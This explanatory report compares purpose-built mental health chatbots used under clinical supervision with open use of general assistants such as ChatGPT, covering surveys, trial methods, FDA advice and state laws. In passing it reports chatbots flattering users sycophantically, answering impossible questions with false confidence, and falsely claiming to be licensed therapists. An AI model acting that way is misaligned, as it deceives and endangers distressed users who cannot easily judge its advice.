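# Mental health chatbots: structured clinical deployment versus open consumer access

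## Two routes to a mental health chatbot, and how their effects are measured

A mental health chatbot is a computer program that converses with people, by text or voice, about difficulties such as anxiety, low mood or loneliness. Some people use a purpose-built chatbot, which clinicians or a company designed for mental health support, sometimes in a trial or clinic where staff decide who may take part and watch for trouble. Far more people confide in a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which they often already have open for work or school. Nobody screens these users, no clinician follows the conversation, and it has no planned end. Most trials concern purpose-built chatbots even though most users talk to general-purpose assistants, which complicates nearly every argument about which route serves people better.

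### Scripts, language models and the "purpose-built" label

Early mental health chatbots followed scripts. Woebot and Wysa, two of the best known, at first relied mainly on decision trees and fixed rules, according to Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026). Writers compose every line beforehand, and the program only chooses among them. A user who taps "anxious" might get a breathing exercise, then a question about the thought that triggered the anxiety. A clinician can read the entire script before any patient sees it, but the program can't respond sensibly to a problem the writers did not foresee.

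A large language model (LLM) writes a new reply each time by predicting what comes next in the conversation, which it learns to do by training on large amounts of text. It can respond on any subject a user raises, so nobody can read all its possible replies in advance. Testers can only sample them, and a company may later put a newer model under the same product name. A good trial of a scripted chatbot is therefore weak evidence about an LLM-based one, even if both have the same brand name.

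LLM-based chatbots also tend towards sycophancy, meaning they agree with users and flatter them. A scripted chatbot flatters users only where its writers scripted it to. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit and research arm of Congress, reviewed the technology in November 2026. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* notes that there is no universal way to turn sycophancy off, so companies have to adjust instructions, training rewards and other settings, and users can reduce it a little through their own settings.

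The term "purpose-built" is imprecise. A purpose-built chatbot may have a therapeutic script, a model with extra training on mental health material, or a general model with detailed instructions on how to behave. The last kind is quite close to an ordinary assistant. GAO, citing developers, describes purpose-built chatbots as trained on mental health data and therapeutic techniques. The Society for Digital Mental Health's *Responsible Integration of Generative AI and Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) says they should draw on specialised data and clinical expertise and keep clear boundaries on their use, but the label alone does not show that a product meets this standard. Buyers in the United States cannot look for regulatory approval either, because as of November 2026 the Food and Drug Administration had authorised no chatbot for mental health care, though GAO reports that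 two companies advertise a designation that speeds up review.

A general assistant becomes a confidant without being designed as one, and often without the user making much of a decision to use it that way. Someone might ask for help wording a message to a partner, then ask whether the partner has a right to be angry, and end up describing the marriage. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students who had used chatbots for mental health support. Of these students, 96% had used ChatGPT, and 29% said one reason was that they use AI for everything. Most sought this support rarely, and for 15 minutes or less.

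Personal conversations are a small share of what people use assistants for. Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, in which 1.9% dealt with relationships and personal reflection. They also cite Anthropic's finding that roughly 6% of conversations with Claude in spring 2026 sought personal guidance, a wider category that includes health questions as well as relationships. But even a small share of users can be many people. OpenAI, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, and 1% of them would be 12 million people.

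### How many people do this

GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) gives a matching figure from a survey of 1,009 young people that November. In that survey, 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationally. The same team's previous survey, with slightly different wording, had found 13.1%. In the November survey, 43% of those who had asked for advice did so at least monthly, and about 6% did so daily or almost daily. The researchers did not ask which chatbot they used, so the figures combine general assistants, companion apps and any other chatbots.

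In England, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) found in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* that only 2.7% of 24,132 students had used AI for mental health support in the past year. They surveyed the students between February and May 2025, when use was growing fast, and the schools were not a random sample. The wording of the question probably also explains much of the gap between this figure and McBain and colleagues' American one. McBain and colleagues asked chatbot users what they had asked chatbots about, while the English survey asked students where they had gone for mental health support and listed AI beside websites, school and specialist services. A teenager who had complained to ChatGPT about a fight with a friend could easily say yes to the American question but not think to mention it in the English survey. Okechukwu and colleagues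 suggest that their framing gave a more conservative estimate.

Two polls of American adults, taken a week apart in early 2026, show the same thing on a smaller scale. In Pew Research Center's (2026) poll of 5,119 adults, 10% said they used chatbots "for emotional support or advice". In a poll of 1,343 adults by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 16% said they had sought information or advice about their mental health from AI in the past year. Looking up the symptoms of a panic attack would count for KFF but presumably not for Pew. When KFF narrowed the question to talking through personal concerns, as with a companion, the share fell to 9%, close to Pew's. Use was much higher among adults under 30, at 28% in KFF's poll and one in five in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

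Most of the much larger figures use a different denominator. Pew's 10% of adults is also 20% of chatbot users, since only about half of adults use chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports "nearly a third" of adults who use generative AI, not of all adults. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites a 2025 survey in which 48.7% of respondents had turned to tools like ChatGPT for mental health help, but all 499 respondents had identified themselves as having a mental health condition.

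Estimates also depend on how respondents are recruited. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found that 35% of 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 used AI for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week. They recruited from a commercial online panel and warn against reading the result as a national estimate. The highest figure for adults in general, 53.6%, comes from a George Mason University survey of 507 people that Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* calls nationally representative. Chance error in a sample that size is around four or five percentage points, too small to explain a gap of nearly 40 points from KFF's figure. The survey's wording included help with managing stress, which may explain some of the gap. For American adults as a whole, 10 to 16% in early 2026 is the better-supported range.

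### The product and the conditions of use

Whether a chatbot is purpose-built or general is a separate question from whether its use is supervised. Product design covers the script or model, its training, its instructions and its response to a crisis. Conditions of use cover who may use the product, for what purpose, for how long, and who monitors its use. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz draws much the same distinction in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, placing the technologies on one range, from specialised models to adapted general ones, and clinical oversight on another.

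In what follows, *structured deployment* means use with a stated purpose, screening of users, human supervision and a defined course. *Open access* means use by anyone, at any time and for any length, with no screening and no clinician. Either kind of chatbot can occur under either set of conditions:

| | Structured deployment | Open access |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose-built chatbot** | Therabot in its trial | Slingshot AI's app Ash |
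| **General-purpose assistant** | ChatGPT as one arm of a trial | Everyday use of ChatGPT |

Therabot is an LLM-based chatbot from Dartmouth College, trained on the techniques of cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and action). Researchers tested it in a four-week randomised trial. Ash is also purpose-built, but the company offered it directly to the public and later withdrew it from at least one market, evidently Britain, since respondents to a user survey mentioned the National Health Service. In that survey, *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, 157 respondents named general-purpose AI as one of their sources of mental health support, and 79% of those who described their habits used it at least weekly, so some people have used both kinds of product.

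Researchers can use ChatGPT in a structured deployment by assigning it to one group in a trial for a set period, with the same checks as the other participants. The model may be identical to the one people use on their own, but the conditions of use are different.

If Therabot's trial participants do better than ordinary ChatGPT users, the cause could be Therabot, the screening that kept some people out, the staff, or the fixed course. To learn about the product, researchers have to compare two chatbots under the same conditions, and to learn about the conditions, they have to vary the supervision or the length of use with a single chatbot. Most of the available evidence comes from studies that do neither cleanly.

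Some real cases also fall between the two routes. Horvitz describes chatbots that talk with patients between therapy sessions and flag passages for the therapist. A trial that enrolls people through an online questionnaire and has nobody reading the conversations is only partly structured, even if its paperwork is formal.

### Scales, effect sizes and comparison groups

Trials commonly measure depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire that asks about the past two weeks, including problems with sleep, appetite and concentration, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Patients score each item from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. By convention, moderate depression starts at 10 and severe depression at 20. The GAD-7 measures anxiety the same way, with seven items and a maximum score of 21. Higher scores are worse on both. Both questionnaires rely on patients'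 own reports and cannot replace a diagnosis, but they are short, and their wide use makes results easier to compare.

User surveys usually record only whether people thought the chatbot helped. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 92% of the young people who had sought advice called it at least somewhat helpful; in the English survey, 56% called the support helpful. The response options differed. Most of the American respondents chose "somewhat helpful", while the English students had a middle option of "neither helpful nor unhelpful". Even a perfectly worded rating would not measure recovery. In the American Academy volume, the psychologist Robert Levenson points out that a person can greatly enjoy talking to a therapy bot and show no reduction in symptoms, and that a clumsy program can still do some good.

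To compare trials that use different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size, usually Cohen's *d*: the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose two groups both start with an average PHQ-9 score of 16. After eight weeks the chatbot group averages 10 and the comparison group 13, and the standard deviation is 6. Then

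*d* = (13 − 10) / 6 = 0.5

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Effect size depends on the spread of patients' scores as well as on the benefit. If the patients were more alike and the standard deviation were 4, the same three-point benefit would give 0.75, so it helps to look at the difference in points too.

The chatbot group in this example improved by six points, and a company could truthfully announce that its users' depression scores fell by more than a third. But the comparison group improved by three points without the chatbot, so only the other three are a treatment effect. Many episodes of depression ease with time, and some people start a medicine or talk to a friend. People also tend to look for help when they feel worst, so their scores are likely to improve afterwards, and a trial's entry rule makes this more likely. If a trial admits only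 people who score 10 or more, someone whose score drifts between 7 and 13 can get in only during a bad spell, and their next score will on average be lower even if nothing has helped. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If people who feel no better then stop answering the questionnaires, the average among those who remain looks better still.

Levenson notes that the problems under treatment may worsen or improve on their own, so a chatbot whose users stay the same might be preventing a decline. Following a single group over time cannot show whether the chatbot had this effect. Similarly, if heavy users of ChatGPT get worse over a month, that alone does not show that ChatGPT made them worse.

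A randomised controlled trial deals with this by assigning people to groups by chance, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck and the same amount of time passes for all of them. The meaning of the result then depends on what the comparison group gets. A *waitlist control* group gets the treatment only after the study ends. This removes the effect of time, but the people in the group know they are waiting, and some may put off looking for other help. They also miss the attention and hope that come with any new treatment. Levenson says such trials almost always find that "something is better than nothing".

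An *active control* group gets another plausible treatment or activity, such as a self-help book, a different app or a human therapist. This is a harder test than a waitlist and tends to produce smaller effect sizes, so a *d* of 0.3 against a good active control may be more impressive than 0.6 against a waitlist. But if a purpose-built chatbot and ChatGPT produce the same fall in PHQ-9 scores, both may have worked, or neither may have and both groups got better with time. Levenson's remedy is to add a minimal-treatment group to show how much people would have improved anyway.

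## The case for confining therapeutic chatbots to structured clinical use

Some clinical researchers want any chatbot that treats mental illness to pass controlled trials before the public can use it, much as a new drug must. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume that "AI must be treated like any health care intervention". He wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the professional associations to apply the safety measures they already use for drugs and psychotherapy, with human experts overseeing the chatbots. Henry Greely, a law professor, argues in the same volume that risky new products should stay in research until proven safe and effective. On this view, people should for now use therapeutic chatbots only in structured deployment.

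### Why satisfied users are not enough

Psychotherapy can do harm. Kleinman wants evaluators to look for suicide, provoked psychosis, and worsening depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Advice that helps one patient can also hurt another, as when encouragement to eat less worsens an eating disorder. Nicholas Jacobson, the Dartmouth researcher behind Therabot, therefore says each condition needs its own safety measures.

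Training a chatbot on good source material does not guarantee that it will be safe. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Jacobson told the committee in November 2025 that his team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, and that these models gave unsafe or ineffective responses. Experts then wrote the training material by hand. A company that had stopped at the transcripts could still have truthfully advertised that its chatbot was trained on real therapy.

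People in distress are badly placed to abandon a bad therapist, human or chatbot, as buyers in many markets soon abandon a bad product. They can't easily tell whether they would have improved anyway, and a sycophantic chatbot may please them most when it helps them least. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the same meeting that language models often fail to recognise an impossible question and answer it with high confidence. A user who doesn't already know the answer has little basis for doubting the response.

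Labels on chatbots don't help much. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) acknowledges that users may not know the difference between a medical device and a wellness app. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, two researchers who spoke at the public hearing, said that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, doubted that warnings would solve the problem, because patients who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed them.

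Grando and Solomonides (2026), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, a briefing for the medical informatics association AMIA, illustrate the worry with an invented patient, Nico, who leaves hospital after a month of treatment for anxiety and substance misuse. No outpatient support is available, so his care team recommends a chatbot, but nobody tells him that it isn't a licensed clinician and can't manage a crisis. He comes to rely on it and stops confiding in his therapist and family. When he expresses hopelessness, it replies with generic motivational prompts, and no alert reaches the clinic. Because clinicians recommended the chatbot, the scenario is also a warning that a referral alone does not amount to structured deployment.

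If treatment can harm patients and they can't judge it themselves, someone else has to, and that person needs to know what the chatbot is for. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron argues in the American Academy volume that safety only has meaning for a particular job. A program that confuses time zones when booking an appointment is a nuisance, but one that makes a mistake with a patient's medicines may injure the patient. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, told the FDA's advisers that developers should begin with a clearly defined therapeutic target. She said that if an LLM-based chatbot starts using a new therapeutic strategy, researchers should test that strategy in a separate trial.

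The advocacy group Public Citizen has urged the FDA to require at least two well-designed randomised trials of each psychotherapy chatbot, possibly comparing it with licensed therapists or drug treatment. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the agency's advisers that no high-quality evidence showed generative AI could deliver mental health treatment. Jacobson had presented Therabot's trial at the same meeting, so the researchers and professional bodies who favour strict testing disagree about what trials have shown so far.

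Trials also have to measure harm, because measuring only average improvement can miss the few people who got much worse. The American Academy volume cites a systematic review that found that only two of a large number of trials explicitly monitored adverse events, although more recent studies have begun to do so.

The last demand is for accountability when something goes wrong, though this part of the case is less settled than its supporters might like. Jacobson thinks developers should bear the main responsibility when their tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister, chief medical and scientific officer at the health company Verily, said that in practice liability usually falls on whoever deploys the technology, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen feared that companies would use FDA authorisation as a shield against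 injured patients. Authorisation could then weaken patients' claims against a product's maker, even as it gave them better evidence about the product.

### How the law turns on intended use

Whether the FDA can demand any of this depends mainly on a product's intended use rather than the underlying technology. According to the FDA's executive summary, software can count as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The law excludes software that is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease.

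Gioia Guerrieri, an FDA psychiatrist, illustrated the boundaries with three apps in *FDA Perspective* (2025), her presentation to the advisers:

- An app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device.
- An app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to patients diagnosed with anxiety falls under "enforcement discretion", meaning that the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements.
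- An app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder, alongside treatment supervised by a clinician, gets the FDA's full oversight.

A company's wording can determine whether its product is regulated. In January 2026 the FDA revised *General Wellness* (2026), its policy on low-risk wellness products. According to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026), a company may claim that a product helps people relax or manage stress without bringing it under regulation, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder.

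Suppose two companies build chatbots on the same model. One sells its chatbot as a treatment for panic disorder, and the other sells its chatbot as a companion for stressful days. A user having a panic attack could type the same message into either and get the same reply, but the first company needs FDA authorisation and the second probably doesn't. A general assistant is even less likely to need it, because its maker offers it for everything from recipes to computer code and need not mention panic.

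Purpose-built chatbots can also remain unregulated. Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, told the committee that its app Ash supports people with stress and relationship problems, and that existing FDA rules already address the risks of such wellness products. When asked how Ash's users would know the difference between wellness and medical care, he said the app repeatedly tells them that it can't diagnose and that they must pair it with professional care. Zuckerman thought the distinction itself was flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The app's intended use doesn't change when that happens.

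Some critics think the FDA could regulate general assistants by looking more closely at how companies present them and how people use them. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that health chatbots such as ChatGPT Health are already devices in law and that the FDA should start treating them that way. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help users understand test results and prepare for appointments, among other things. In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) draw on research into everyday chatbot use to argue that open-ended conversation fits poorly with the idea of an intended use. Unlike a blood pressure monitor, a chat can change purpose from one message to the next.

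### What the FDA's advisers recommended

On 6 November 2025 the FDA took these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by excluding broadly available AI tools and limiting the discussion to products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions. The committee's advice therefore did not cover the general assistants that people were already using.

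The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that the agency presented to the committee. A patient with major depressive disorder has consistently refused therapy but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes an LLM-based device that imitates conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The device is for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

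The committee saw benefits, especially earlier and wider access to therapy for patients in rural and other poorly served areas. But it wanted a clinician to evaluate each patient fully before prescribing, partly because drug use or a metabolic illness can produce psychiatric symptoms. It also thought the patient and clinician should agree in advance what to do if symptoms got worse, and that the prescriber should be able to see information about the patient's use of the device. Automated reminders could explain that the device was for a particular condition and a specific duration. Members also discussed a button that would connect the patient to further help with a single tap. Apart from the button and the reminders, most of these measures concern the conditions of use and would apply whatever model ran the device.

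The committee wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than a waitlist and to measure how well patients function in daily life, as well as their PHQ-9 scores. It also wanted developers to report how often the device missed signs of danger, and to test it in stages, starting with clinicians overseeing its use.

The FDA's first variation on the case made the device available over the counter to people already diagnosed with depression. The committee judged the risk significantly higher, even though the therapy was the same and only the prescriber had been removed. It would consider such sales only for mild depression, with a reliable check on the diagnosis and strong evidence that the device worked as well without supervision as with it. A trial comparing the two would measure the value of supervision.

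Two further variations let the device diagnose people as well as treat them, first for depression and then for several conditions related to sadness. Members thought each step increased the risk. A sound diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and they did not believe current AI systems could do this reliably. They also worried that poorer patients would get the chatbot while others got a person. For patients aged 21 and under, they wanted large paediatric trials and continuous clinician oversight even when the device was prescribed, and they were very uncomfortable with any over-the-counter use.

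The experts had to judge a hypothetical product without trials of anything quite like it. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that some of the agency's questions seemed to shock the committee members and at times left them speechless. The committee's advice is good evidence of what cautious specialists would require, but it can't establish how much harm those requirements would prevent.

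The FDA has not turned the advice into rules. At the time of the meeting it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, all based on other technologies. It still had not authorised a mental health chatbot by the time of GAO's review in November 2026.

The FDA has cleared other psychiatric software. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, lists Motivista, which the FDA cleared in July 2026 for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, for use alongside care managed by a clinician. Moen also describes TEMPO, a pilot programme that the FDA announced in December 2025. It is open to digital devices for conditions including depression and anxiety, if patients use them with clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. Both examples closely fit the structured model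 because they tie the software to a clinician's care.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes no change in policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper would rank risk on two scales: how far the software directs or takes action, and how bad the consequences of an error would be. A chatbot that explains what depression is would rank low on the first scale, and one that changed a patient's treatment by itself would rank high. The paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices, and Covington's lawyers think formal policy could be months or years away. More than 500 comments had come in by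 the time RAPS, the association of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*.

### State bans on AI therapy

Some states went further than the FDA's advisers. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) names Illinois among the states taking up the issue. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy to the public there, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for some supplementary tasks such as keeping records. Patients must consent in writing before software records or transcribes a session.

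The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational material that is not presented as therapy.

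Illinois's ban on therapy chatbots is a different policy from confining them to clinics. The FDA's advisers could imagine a doctor prescribing a therapy chatbot to a suitable patient and following the results. In Illinois, a licensed therapist may not let a chatbot hold a therapeutic conversation with a client, and the law has no exemption for chatbots that have done well in trials. The ban protects patients from bad chatbots, but it would also keep good ones out of clinics, where staff could best supervise them.

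The Act probably does less about general assistants. A company that neither offers nor advertises therapy can argue that the prohibition doesn't cover its product, even if many people in Illinois tell it about their depression. This licensing rule therefore has the same difficulty as rules based on intended use.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, a 2025 law, bars AI providers from representing that a system can provide professional mental health care or that a chatbot is a therapist. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. That wording fits a purpose-built chatbot much better than a general assistant. Penalties run up to $15,000. Utah's House Bill 452, also from 2025, lets companies offer mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that the user is talking to AI, and restricts advertising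 and the sale of users' data.

State legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors signed 16 into law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). These figures cover chatbot legislation in general, so they don't show how many states have banned AI therapy.

The courts may decide whether licensing law applies to general-purpose assistants. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. If the plaintiff wins, the chatbot's maker would be liable for what it told a user, regardless of how it was advertised.

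### Woebot and the cost of following the rules

The main objection to this regulation is that it burdens the wrong products. A company that describes its chatbot as a treatment, runs trials and approaches the FDA incurs large costs. A company that calls a similar chatbot a wellness aid avoids most of those costs, and one that sells a general assistant can gain millions of distressed users without making any health claim. Careful developers then leave the market, and their users turn to something less tested.

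Woebot Health shut down its chatbot, Woebot, on 30 June 2025. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, told the health news outlet STAT that it did so largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, and that AI was moving faster than the regulators. The company had wanted to use large language models, which the FDA had not yet worked out how to regulate.

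Darcy describes some of the expense in the American Academy volume. Woebot Health had a safety committee that included a clinical psychologist and a physician and was chaired by a paid outside physician. A separate head of device vigilance, who had a doctorate, reviewed safety events, and statisticians, research assistants and managers handled the data and paperwork. The company had to report serious events within 24 hours of learning about them. Darcy still supports safety governance but warns that when it is "prohibitively expensive and painfully slow", companies may be tempted to operate as if they were unregulated.

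Other developers made related complaints to the FDA's advisers. The head of CooperSoft, a small software company, described the financial hurdles that small firms face. Grace Chang of Kintsugi, which screens for depression by analysing people's voices, complained of long reviews and uncertainty over who would pay for the product. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. These witnesses all have a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but the problems they describe may still be real.

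Woebot's closure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the explanation comes from its founder and a scripted chatbot would have struggled to compete with ChatGPT under any rules. Money was a problem for the whole field. Bradley Karlin of the federal health research agency ARPA-H told the committee that insurers did not yet cover standalone conversational tools and tended to favour FDA-cleared prescription products. Authorisation costs developers money, but it can also help them earn revenue from insurers.

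Woebot's safety record also doesn't show that the precautions were unnecessary. Darcy reports that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. Among so many people, some must have been hospitalised or died for reasons unrelated to the app. A count of zero suggests that the monitoring missed most of what happened to users, understandably, since it relied on their own reports, follow-up surveys and reviews of flagged conversations. The record is also for a scripted chatbot, not an LLM-based one.

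Supporters of strict rules can answer that the unfairness is a reason to regulate the untested products too. Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient asked the FDA to treat AI companions as medical devices, and the Petrie-Flom Center's argument would also cover health versions of general assistants. Greely argues for acting quickly, citing the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are clear, so many people and companies depend on it that control is slow and expensive. For general assistants, most of that early period has already passed.

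Regulators could also lower the cost while still requiring proof. In its discussion paper, the FDA raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. Jacobson suggests that developers continuously test their models as they change, while the FDA audits the process. He supports high standards for safety and effectiveness, but he warned the committee against prescription-only rules and against tying each product to a single diagnosis, since patients often have several conditions. Abrams objects that the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later. Zuckerman doubts that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change so often. Her doubt applies even more strongly to her allies' hope of regulating general assistants as well.

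This reply works best for a product that claims to treat an illness, because its maker chose to make the claim and can reasonably bear the cost of proving it. It is much less persuasive as a plan for protecting most of the people who now confide in chatbots, because they use products that make no such claim. Suppose a woman with mild depression can't get an appointment and would use a tested therapy chatbot if one were on sale. A rule that keeps it off the market helps her if she then finds a therapist, or if the chatbot would have harmed her. But if she opens ChatGPT instead, the rule has led her to use a product that nobody had to test for that purpose.

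## The case for open access to general assistants

Supporters of open access usually argue that general assistants do more good than the alternatives people really have, though few writers defend wholly unsupervised use as an ideal. For most people with a mental disorder, the alternative is very little help rather than a good therapist. Someone who can't get an appointment can try ChatGPT for free at any hour, and may tell it things she wouldn't tell a doctor. If regulators made assistants refuse such conversations, many users might get no help at all.

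### The treatment gap

Only 6.9% of people with a mental or substance use disorder get effective treatment, according to Vigo, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Treatment for Mental and Substance Use Disorders in 21 Countries*. They analysed interviews with nearly 57,000 people. National Elf Service's *Closing the care gap*, a summary of the research, breaks the figure down into steps. Of people with a disorder, 46.5% thought they needed treatment. Of those, 34.1% saw a health professional. Of the people in treatment, 82.9% got at least a minimal amount of it, and 47.0% of these got the treatment that published standards recommend for their disorder. Multiplying the four steps gives

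0.465 × 0.341 × 0.829 × 0.470 ≈ 0.062

or about 6%. The remainder are people who entered treatment without thinking they needed it, often because someone pressed them to. "Effective" here means that the care met a standard, not that the patient recovered, and the interviews took place between 2001 and 2019, so the figure may be out of date for some countries.

More people get at least some treatment in the United States. The federal mental health agency, SAMHSA (2026), estimates that 54.6 million American adults had a mental illness in 2025 and that 50.9% of them received treatment, leaving almost 27 million untreated. Even among the 18.2 million with a serious mental illness, about a third received none.

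SAMHSA also asked people who felt they needed treatment why they hadn't received it. Of these, 61.4% cited cost, 48.3% didn't have enough time, and 44.9% didn't know how or where to get help. A free assistant on a phone removes most of these obstacles. But the most common reason, which 72.9% gave, was that they thought they should be able to handle the problem on their own. Asking ChatGPT probably feels more like handling it on your own than seeing a therapist does. An assistant can also reach some of the people in Vigo and colleagues' first step, who don't think they need treatment, because they can use it without first deciding that they are patients.

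There are also too few clinicians. About half of American psychologists can't take on anyone new, and over a third won't take insurance, according to American Psychological Association survey data in Quartz's *Why people are turning to AI chatbots instead of therapists*. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports average waits of more than three months for mental health services. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a federal projection that the United States will be short of about 43,800 psychiatrists and 99,800 psychologists by 2038. About half the world's people live in countries with no more than one psychiatrist per 200,000 people.

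This shortage also limits structured deployment. The FDA's advisers wanted evaluation and follow-up for each patient, which would take less time than weekly therapy but require the same clinicians.

### Who confides in a general assistant, and why

Lack of care seems to be only part of the reason people ask AI for mental health advice. A KFF poll of American adults found that 30% of the uninsured had done so in the past year, compared with 14% of the insured. But in surveys of users and patients, many respondents already have a therapist.

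Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveyed new patients at a university hospital's psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 812 who answered the main question, 245 (30.1%) had ever consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The share was 27.3% among patients who had never had psychotherapy, 29.5% among past psychotherapy patients and 31.6% among current ones, but these differences could be due to chance. Users were on average about nine years younger than non-users and were more likely to be women, students or unemployed. Of the users, 62% named ChatGPT, and only one named Honestly AI, a chatbot designed for mental health. Among those who said how often they had used a chatbot in the past three months, about a third had done so once, 54% weekly and 14% daily.

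The clinic asked the question of consecutive patients, so the sample wasn't selected for enthusiasm about AI. But it excludes the people the treatment-gap argument depends on, those who never reach a clinic.

Besides students, Bernaerts and colleagues' Belgian survey included 276 members of the public who had used chatbots for mental health support. They were recruited through LinkedIn, newspaper and magazine articles, and lectures. About 82% of those who answered a question about treatment were in treatment or had been. The most common reason for using a chatbot was that it was always available (70%). About half said they felt well supported, 38% found it easier than talking to a real person, 33% mentioned that it was free or cheaper than professional care, and 26% mentioned anonymity.

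People at higher risk gave reasons that had even less to do with access. For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) read Reddit posts about AI and distress, then turned the recurring themes into a survey of 202 American adults from Prolific, an online research panel. All had used AI for emotional support in the past year and had recently had a mental health problem, and just over half had had suicidal thoughts. Yet 71.3% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

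When the researchers asked participants why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62.4% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, and 53.0% said they feared judgement or misunderstanding. Only 30.7% said they couldn't afford professional help, and 29.2% said they couldn't get it soon enough. About one in five were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that a hospital admission would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. The questionnaire offered more reasons about relationships than about access, which may have skewed the result, but the gap is large.

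Varadarajan and colleagues use the term "disclosure gap" for situations where help exists but asking for it has negative consequences. Bernaerts and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since 64% of the members of the public who were in treatment at the time had not told their therapist about the chatbot. None of these surveys measured whether people disclose more to a machine, but the reasons people gave for preferring one make it likely.

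Supporters of open access can point to the disclosure gap, which more clinics and cheaper therapy would not close. A supervised chatbot might not close it either, because someone who confides in ChatGPT knowing that no clinician will read the conversation could well stop confiding once a clinician does.

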